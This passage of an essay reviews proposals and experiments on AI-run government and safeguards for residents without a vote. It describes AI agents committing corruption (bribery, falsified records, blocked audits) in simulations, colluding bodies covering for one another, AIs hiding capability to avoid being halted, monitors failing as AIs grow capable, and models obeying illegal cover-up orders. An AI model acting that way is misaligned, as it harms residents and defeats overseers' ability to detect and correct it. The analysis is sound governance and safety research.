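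Suppose 100 agents, each with a different owner, agree to buy up a district's cheap night-time electricity. Each owner saves 10 a month, and each of the 500 tenants who own no agent pays 4 more. The owners gain 1,000 in total and the tenants lose 2,000. Every agent has served its owner honestly, and some owners may never learn that the tenants' bills went up. The constitutional check wouldn't stop the plan, because it covers only whether the budget is within limits, the agents are able to do the work, the branches stay separate and the tasks fit together. The funders could add a limit that protects tenants, but the design doesn't require them to.

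The tenant meets the rule that judges can't have ties to a participating agent, but judges must also put down a deposit. In the standard setting, each judge's deposit equals the project's value divided by the number of judges, so a $700,000 project with seven judges would require $100,000 from each. Ruan and Zhang intend the deposit to make bribery too expensive. Winning over five of the seven judges would cost at least $500,000, but someone who stood to gain more than that could still afford it. The deposit also excludes most people who own no agent.

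When Ruan and Zhang published the design in April 2026, they had results only from small pilots with five agents. In September, Rehm still described AgentCity as having no completed evaluation. The main planned experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four arrangements, from no rules to the full design, and repeat each ten times. Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 hostile agents, five of which would vote as a bloc, and remove 20 agents with good reputations.

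The planned measures include how many projects the agents finish, whether a shared resource lasts, how quickly judges act against the bloc and whether funders stay confident. None of them covers what happens to people who are neither funders nor owners. The human judges will also be simulated and follow fixed rules. Success would therefore show that the design works for its participants, but would give little evidence about what happens to the tenant.

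### People as one of four powers

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) starts from society as a whole instead of an economy of agents. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and businesses, and proposes checks and balances among all four. Something counts as an actor if others treat its outputs as decisions, have to plan around what it does and can't easily bypass it. The paper doesn't claim that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. For example, a bank that freezes an account because of a fraud-detection system's output is treating that output as a decision.

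This framework gives the tenant a place that AgentCity doesn't, because she belongs to "People", one of its four powers, whether or not she owns anything. But it assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, where voters can dismiss governments. Voters in the four-body country can't, so being counted among the People doesn't give the tenant any power there. She fails the framework's own test for an actor, because the four bodies can easily bypass her and don't have to plan around her.

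The framework is useful for judging whether an overseer is independent. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues assign universities and charities to one of the main actors based on factors such as who funds them and whom they answer to. By that standard, an audit body that depends on AI companies for its funding and its AI model would be part of the business sector, even if its constitution described it differently.

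Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, would divide "People" into communities with powers of their own. They argue that the people whom a public algorithm governs must authorise it, and that local bodies such as tenant councils should be able to reject its use in their areas. This power would turn tenants from non-participants into participants. But they base their argument on American constitutional law, which human judges and officials enforce. If AIs also ran the courts, a council's refusal would take effect only if those AIs upheld it.

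### Experiments with simulated AI governments

Researchers have begun to test institutions by giving AI agents a small government to run. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing the rules can change what a group of agents does even when their preferences and payoffs stay the same. This supports the idea that the design of institutions matters, but behavior doesn't always change in the direction a constitution writer would expect.

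The most encouraging result comes from *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025), which simulated a country with 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister, over ten legislative sessions. The agents had painful life stories and hidden agendas, and faced a budget crisis and a water shortage. An index of power-seeking averaged 1.85 under a minimal constitution with free debate. It fell to 0.92 under a charter that required legislators and the executive to put public welfare first and include minorities, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also ran the debates. A score for citizens' welfare rose from −0.21 to 0.18.

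The index searches the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for certain kinds of language, such as calls to suspend civil liberties, so a charter that tells agents to value the public could change how they talk without changing how they act. All three reported versions used the same voting system and none of the comparisons tested separate branches, so the improvement came from instructions and mediation.

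*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) came closer to testing separate branches. Its agents played government institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court, under three constitutions. One separated the branches (28 agents), one concentrated power in a central planning system (21 agents), and one combined an elected parliament with public planning (23 agents). Another AI checked the transcripts for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. The table gives the share of runs in which it found at least one.

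| Model | Separated branches | Central planning | Parliament with public planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 88% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Separated branches did much worse than the parliamentary system with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude, they also did worse than central planning. But each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so the true rate for Claude could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97% under separated branches, and from almost zero to 45% under the parliamentary system. The parliamentary system also had a constitutional court, an electoral commission and a council for workers, so both systems had checks. The constitutions differed in too many ways to show which feature mattered.

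Severe corruption appeared in all of Qwen3.5-4B's runs, but in only 80% of the larger Qwen3.5-9B's runs under central planning and 50% under the parliamentary system. S P and Kumaraguru suggest, based on the 4B model's results, that a capable enough model can overwhelm any constitution, but the larger model's lower rates count against this.

The experiment also might not detect joint disregard. It defines corruption as the abuse of public power for private benefit, and its scoring includes harm to institutions but doesn't separately measure harm to residents. In the power shortage, each body follows the rules and hides nothing, so an AI judge might well find no corruption even though the tenant's flat stays cold.

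Rehm's fishery experiment gives the best evidence on how a group decides whom to leave out. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish a round. Under self-government, they could propose and vote on laws written as short computer programs, and they were bound by the laws that passed. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that lasted to the end without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, although this increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, the share was 2.5% with self-government and zero without it.

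The agents often proposed laws to remove members but seldom passed them. Rehm then varied what voters saw about one removal law. When a preview named the agent that would lose its place, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen in a later round and the preview named nobody, 55% were. Voters knew the delayed law would remove an agent, since two-thirds of those who saw a summary of it mentioned the removal in their reasons. Naming the agent that would later be removed cut support by 39 percentage points if that agent was the voter, but by only 5.5 points if it was another agent.

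So the agents in Rehm's experiment protected themselves much more than they protected one another, and they protected themselves by voting, which the tenant cannot do. The electricity rule also resembles the delayed law, since it names nobody and causes harm only when there is a shortage.

Procedure and resources also made some difference. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 points when voters were told that removal required a proven violation and a prior warning, but by only 10 when they were told that the agent would die. When groups facing the worst shortage began with a reserve of 100 units, all five members survived in 10 of 40 runs, and agents almost stopped proposing removals.

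*Law in Silico* (2025) describes a simulated legal system that could give injured parties a larger role. Its AI legislature reviews agents' lawsuits, especially those that no existing law covers, and can add or change laws in response. If residents could sue in such a system, the tenant's lawsuit over a cold flat could lead to a new rule even if no governing body had its own reason to propose one.

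None of these experiments separately measured harm to people outside the governing group. Srinivasan and Patapati scored the welfare of the simulated country's citizens, and everyone in Rehm's fishery could vote. Researchers could measure this harm fairly easily by adding residents who need fish but can't vote, and counting how many go hungry under each set of institutions. They could then give those residents an election, an ombudsman or a right to sue, one at a time, and see which keeps them fed.

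## Safeguards proposed for people who have no seat

An election, an ombudsman or a right to sue would each give the tenant a formal way to object to her cold flat. Other proposals would limit what AI bodies may do, change how developers train them, or give residents control over something the bodies need. We can test each proposal on two versions of the four-body country. In one, the bodies are honest and follow the rules, but none has a reason of its own to care whether homes are warm. In the other, they have secretly agreed to keep the electricity and cover for one another.

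Most of these safeguards could work while people still run the courts, the police and the power stations. They would be harder to enforce once AIs are far more capable than people, because whoever enforces them would then have to care about people or have something to lose.

### Rules that only people can amend

AgentCity lets only humans change its foundational contracts. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider describes a similar arrangement for online communities. An AI agent would run each community's platform under a constitution that members write in ordinary language. The constitution could set the vote needed to amend it, and a large enough majority could override the agent. Schneider used to prefer fixed software because it always gives the same result from the same inputs. He has reluctantly become more open to AI agents, partly because people find ways to obey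 fixed rules while defeating their purpose.

Residents of the four-body country could adopt a rule that no home may fall below 18°C while any data centre has power. Honest bodies would carry it out and couldn't repeal it, so the tenant's flat would stay warm, but colluding bodies could apply it differently without changing the text. The court might decide that a building with a faulty boiler isn't a home, or the audit body might accept readings from a sensor beside a radiator. An AI that interprets a rule's purpose has more room to do this than fixed software, so a limit built into the switches would protect the tenant better, as long as the executive body can't replace the switches.

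Keeping amendments under human control may also keep the rules short enough to read. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes asking AI agents with different goals to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing of substance. A tenant could easily miss an exception for data centres in a document that long.

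### Human courts and vetoes

Residents could also insist on human judges. Unlike an AI court, the judges would live in homes that the electricity rule leaves cold, so they would have their own reason to strike the rule down. Almeida and colleagues also want people to lead audits and to define and record each AI agent's objectives, so that someone remains responsible for what it does. But they warn that machines make decisions far faster than people can oversee them.

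If the executive body makes a million decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to review one, reviewing them all would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. A hundred reviewers could check about 1%. If the body wrongly cut off 1,000 homes that day, a random 1% sample would include about ten of them, so the reviewers would probably notice. They would have only a 1% chance of finding a mistake that affected a single tenant, so that tenant would still need a way to complain.

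A veto also raises the question of what happens when people don't respond. If the drafting body proposes 1,000 rules a month and people can study only 50, the other 950 either take effect unread or lapse. Hall thinks requiring human approval for everything would give up the speed that makes AI government attractive. He suggests identifying the decisions where oversight is essential, such as deploying a powerful new model or letting AI into a new area of government.

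Honest bodies would explain their proposals accurately and obey a veto, but colluding bodies could write misleading summaries. Judges who relied on them might approve a rule they would have rejected if they had understood it. People can tell that a flat is cold without following an AI's reasoning, so they could make approval depend on results. For example, the executive body's authority could lapse each month unless a human panel confirmed that homes were warm. But an executive body that controls the switches and the police could ignore the panel, just as it could ignore the AI court.

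### Monitors from outside the AI population

Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AIs they watch, so that the chance of detecting misaligned AIs doesn't fall as they spread.

An outside monitor may need only a thermometer to detect cold homes. A tenants' group could measure the temperature in 200 random flats each week without using any of the four bodies' data. The readings would reveal cold homes even if the bodies colluded to report that homes were warm, but they wouldn't reveal a secret agreement that existed only in messages between AIs.

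Finding that kind of agreement gets harder as AIs become more capable. Mohseni's simulation assumes that if every AI acted as a monitor, they would catch 82% of misaligned AIs at a capability of 1, 45% at 10 and 8% at 100. Monitoring in the earlier example, which works only if the chance of detection is above 20%, would stop working at a capability of about 35. Mohseni chose this rate of decline for illustration, and nobody knows how fast detection would worsen in practice. A thermometer would stay as accurate however capable the AIs became, provided they couldn't tamper with it. But the tenants' group would still need someone to act on its findings.

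### Registered identities for AIs

Brin's plan for AIs to report one another works only if others can tell them apart. In WIRED, he proposes that every AI above a certain level of ability keep a "soul kernel", an identifying record stored in a particular piece of hardware. Anyone dealing with the AI could confirm its identity by contacting that hardware. Weaker AIs would need a stronger registered one to vouch for them. He prefers hardware to a purely digital record because future AIs might defeat security methods that look sound today. In Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he still calls for a unique digital licence for every agent.

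Brin wants people, institutions and friendly AIs to refuse to do business with any AI that can't identify itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that voluntary refusal would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI. False credentials may fool unsophisticated customers, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. The paper therefore proposes eventually requiring AIs that act in public to register, and businesses to check the registration.

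Arbel and colleagues propose that AIs act through "A-corps", companies that AIs run and identifiable humans own. A public registry would show which A-corp an agent works for and what it may do. For example, the registry might allow an agent to spend up to $10,000 in a single market until a set date, and any larger payment would fail. An A-corp would also own property that a court could confiscate. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to share control of this property only with AIs that have the same goals, so each A-corp would act as a single party that the law could deter.

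Registration does little for the tenant if the four bodies are honest, because everyone already knows which body wrote the electricity rule, and the rule is legal. It helps more against collusion, because signed records could show which body secretly diverted electricity, and limited permissions could block the diversion. But the tenant is in the same position as the pedestrian, because she can't refuse to deal with her government. If the executive body also ran the registry, it could grant itself any permission it wanted.

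### AIs that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. These agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person, as Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. A related article in Lawfare argues that AIs in high-stakes government work should refuse to violate constitutional law, criminal law and other core prohibitions, unlike "AI henchmen", which would carry out unlawful orders. Law-following AIs could make up for the loss of human officials who might refuse such orders.

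LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* gives several reasons to train AIs on law instead of morality. Law comes from a small set of recognised sources, such as constitutions and statutes. It is usually more precise than morality and has procedures for settling disagreements about what it means.

Models differ greatly in how often they refuse illegal instructions. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a chief executive told AI agents to help cover up fraud and violence. In ten runs each, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and GLM 4.7 never refused.

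Less blatant pressure can also lead models to break rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants for companies. Financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees and information about how peers had fared each led to large failures to comply. Stating the penalty for a violation could backfire, because the agent could then weigh the penalty against the benefits instead of treating the rule as a duty. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained their models predicted which models would comply, so a government would have to test each model on the government's own rules.

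Even if the governing bodies were honest and followed the law, the tenant would still be cold, because the electricity rule is lawful. Her own AI might not help her get around the rule either. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

Training AI systems to follow the law would make some kinds of collusion much harder. The audit body would refuse to falsify readings, and the executive body would obey a ruling it disliked. The bodies could still agree to change the law first, unless a higher law that they can't amend guarantees heat. The AI's training enforces this obedience, so the protection lasts only as long as whoever trains the next version wants it to.

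### Rights to property and income

The respect for property that Hanson and Assadi hope for wouldn't help the tenant, who has no savings. Arbel and colleagues suggest taxing A-corps and giving the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone as a basic income. They think such taxes might discourage work less among AIs than among people, because AIs may not value leisure. Critics object that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that people could still vote for limits on A-corps, but nobody in the four-body country has that vote.

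Whether the tenant has a right to money or to electricity matters as much as what the right is worth. An income of 1,000 a month would cover basic costs of 800, but she would need 2,400 if AIs bid up the prices of land and energy until those costs tripled. A share of AI revenue would grow with the AI economy, though perhaps more slowly than her costs. With a right to enough electricity to heat her flat, she could keep heating it however high the price rose. That right would also help in the winter shortage, when money can't buy the electricity that the rule reserves for data centres.

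Honest bodies would deliver the payments the law promised, but colluding ones could stop them, or continue them while raising rents and charges. Even secure payments would give recipients no say in how the bodies govern.

Ownership could give residents both income and a say. Arbel and colleagues note that an A-corp's owner could take out all its assets and close it down. If each resident held one equal voting share in the companies that ran the four bodies, residents could together use a similar power. The shares would have to be impossible to sell, or poor tenants might sell theirs as soon as they needed money. Courts would have to enforce the owners' rights, which they could do only while the AIs running the companies still obeyed the courts.

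### Why people should seek commitments early

People have more to bargain with while they can still stop the transition to independent AIs. Mohseni models this bargaining in two periods. After the first, people can halt the transition and keep the deal they have. If they let it continue, they bargain again with an AI that is more capable and less dependent on them.

For example, people might have a living standard of 120 under the current deal, compared with 100 before AI. If development continues, there will be enough for people to have 150 and for the AI to gain enormously. But an AI with strong bargaining power would leave people with only 60. People who foresee this will halt development at 120, and both sides will miss out on the gains. If the AI can bind itself now to leave people with at least 130, people will let it continue and both sides will benefit.

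Mohseni proves that if the AI can bind itself in the first period, people halt only when no later division would make one side better off without making the other worse off. If the AI can't bind itself, people have more reason to halt the more independent the later AI is and the better it bargains.

The two sides must also bargain over the promise itself, so its timing matters. If people wait until the AI can dictate terms, it may promise them only 65. An early promise can give them much better terms, but whatever enforces it must keep working against an AI that may learn to get around it.

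Moderate alignment doesn't solve the problem. Mohseni computed outcomes for many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. Wasteful halts occurred in 65% of the combinations when the AI didn't care about people, and in 86% when its alignment was 0.8, because people then had a better deal in the first period and so had more to lose. The halts disappeared only when alignment was close to 1. These percentages come from one illustrative example and aren't forecasts.

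People also need to know when to use their power to halt AIs. If the rule is to stop any AI that becomes too capable, every capable AI has a reason to hide its ability, even an aligned one that wants to continue its work. If continuing is worth 100 to an AI and tests catch hidden ability 60% of the time, the AI can expect to gain from hiding whenever the drawbacks of hiding are worth less than 40 to it. Mohseni therefore recommends that people also track how much AIs still depend on human labour, chips and power. In the four-body country, people could record which grid repairs still need human engineers.

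Residents would need to secure the heating guarantee before they handed over the government. Honest bodies would keep a written promise for as long as it remained law. To hold against colluding bodies, the promise would need a physical form, such as a separate power line to homes, with switches that only people could reach.

### Who controls the scarce inputs

Control of computing or electricity could give people leverage without an AI enforcer, but Mohseni shows that an AI's dependence on people isn't enough on its own. Suppose two towns can each supply the technicians that a data centre needs. Their work is worth 100 to the AI, and each town would have 40 without a contract. If one town asks for 80, the other can ask for 70. They undercut each other until both ask for about 40, even though the AI can't operate without technicians. The towns could get more only by bargaining together.

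The same logic makes it risky to let a small group control computing. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. The elite stays above its pre-AI living standard without any alignment until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, where 1 means it doesn't need people at all. To stay above theirs, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when the AI's independence is only 0.5. Much of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that other people bargain less effectively and lose more in a conflict. If they had the elite's advantages in both respects, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

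If a few grid engineers or chip companies held this control, the tenant would again depend on their willingness to use it for her. Such a human elite could be as dangerous to her as the AIs.

One way to spread control would be to require many districts, say 26 of 50, to renew the data centres' power supply each month. The AIs could then offer benefits to the 26 districts that would accept the least and neglect the other 24. A rule that any payment must go equally to every resident would prevent some of this. Requiring approval from 40 districts would also help, because any 11 could then block renewal. Requiring all 50 would let the AIs, or a foreign rival, block everything by winning over a single district, much as Poland's neighbours exploited its parliamentary veto.

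Districts could use this power against honest and colluding bodies alike, since they could withhold approval until homes were warm without proving why the homes were cold. The districts would need to be able to cut the data centres' power without cutting their own. They would also need to act together, and people in warm districts might not bother to help a cold one.

This kind of leverage weakens if AIs can build their own power stations, move abroad or run on less computing. People would need to limit hidden reserves and keep control of new supplies as well as old ones.

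### An AI representative for every resident

People could also try to keep up with AI government by using their own AIs. Hall imagines giving each citizen an AI delegate that would watch council meetings, track elected representatives, suggest how to vote, claim benefits and file comments on new rules. In the four-body country, the tenant's delegate could find the electricity rule within minutes of publication and object before winter. It could also take part in thousands of exchanges that she would never have time to follow.

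Hall says the stated values of such delegates can drift as they work. In his group's research, agents with repetitive, grinding tasks more often took on the persona of an aggrieved Marxist. He says others can also manipulate the delegates. When he had an AI recommend votes on shareholder proposals, small changes in wording easily changed its recommendations.

The third problem is that the company behind the model controls the delegate. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told her agent to file a complaint against that company. He wants something close to a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put a client's interests first, and technology that would make violations detectable. He would start with low-stakes uses such as school board meetings.

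If the four bodies are honest, a good delegate could win exemptions and payments the tenant didn't know about. It could also bring her complaint to any court or human panel with the power to help. If the bodies are colluding, they could accept the complaint and do nothing, or get the delegate's developer to make it less persistent. The delegate can speak for her, but it gives her leverage only if she already has something the bodies need.

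### When each person has a separate agent

Even delegates that are loyal may, together, serve people badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had an agent. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, when the separate agents could communicate.

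| Setting | What users shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | A computing budget too small for every job | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Code changes | Machines that test changes before a release deadline | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
| Personal assistants | A group food order or booking | Honoured one user's special request about twice as often | About half as often |

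The first two rows give the value of completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

The teams failed in different ways. On the research jobs, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. In the clinic, many agents offered urgent patients a later date or other advice when they could have moved a routine appointment. In the personal assistant setting, almost every special request went to the agent that placed the order, but often arrived after that agent had committed.

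Specific fixes helped a lot. Some research teams of four and eight users did better than the single agent once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, both above the single agent. When personal assistants had to read their messages before placing an order, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when Paliskara and colleagues reran them without this rule.

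These results suggest that if 500 tenants each had their own delegate, each delegate could wait for another to challenge the electricity rule. They don't mean that residents should trust one governing AI to look after everyone. The single agent in the experiments had no interests that conflicted with the users', and nobody tested whether it would protect people from a more powerful party.

Separate delegates could also weaken the tenants' bargaining position by competing with one another, which is why Mohseni's suppliers earn so little. If the executive body needed 100 of the 500 tenants to give up their evening heating, the delegates might undercut one another until the payment barely covered the discomfort. A tenants' association with one lead delegate could refuse on behalf of all 500. Its members would need to be able to replace the lead, or it would be another unaccountable AI.

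### People with weak agents or none

Paying for a better delegate may also become a way to gain at other people's expense. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. But people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of 28 people who had both models in different runs, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

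This was a small experiment in a friendly market. In another test, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's. The gap could be much larger in government, where a tenant's cheap delegate would face bodies with their own data centres. It could also be harder to notice, because the tenant would rarely learn what a better delegate would have won.

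In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) say people can differ in whether they have AI agents, how good those agents are and how many they can run. A property company with 1,000 agents could overwhelm a public consultation even if each agent was no better than a tenant's. If governments design services around agents, people without one may struggle to use them. People with few alternatives may rely most on their agents, and so suffer most when the service fails. But Sharp and colleagues think public agents could help poorer people by filling in forms and finding benefits they are entitled to.

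*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It doesn't predict an easy solution. Matching agents by ability could work in a market, but the tenant can't choose a weaker government to negotiate with. A basic service would help her more, as long as the executive body didn't run it or control its budget. Some people will still refuse an agent or find they can't use one, and they would need human advocates and a tenants' association that represents them by default.

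### Comparing the safeguards

The table lists who would have to enforce each safeguard once AIs are far more capable than people.

| Safeguard | Danger it meets | Enforcer | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that only people can amend | Joint disregard | Whoever controls the switches and software | The bodies reinterpret or bypass the rule |
| Human courts and vetoes | Joint disregard, and collusion that people can recognise | Whoever carries out the rulings | Too many decisions, misleading summaries or ignored rulings |
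| Outside monitors | Hidden harm and collusion | Whoever acts on the reports | Detection gets worse, or nobody acts |
| Registered AI identities | Collusion that leaves a record | The registry, and businesses that refuse unregistered AIs | The harm is lawful, or the bodies control the registry |
| AIs that obey the law | Unlawful orders and unlawful collusion | The AI's own training | The harm is lawful, or someone retrains the AI |
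| Property and income rights | Poverty | Courts and tax authorities | The bodies stop paying, or prices outrun payments |
| Early commitments | AIs changing the terms once they are stronger | A device that people build while they can still halt the transition | AIs outwit the device, or people wait too long |
| Broad control of computing and power | Joint disregard and collusion | Residents acting together | AIs find another supply, or a small group takes control |
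| Personal AI representatives | Decisions that residents can't follow or contest | The agent's provider, and any body that must answer complaints | Agents are weak, disloyal or divided, or the bodies ignore them |
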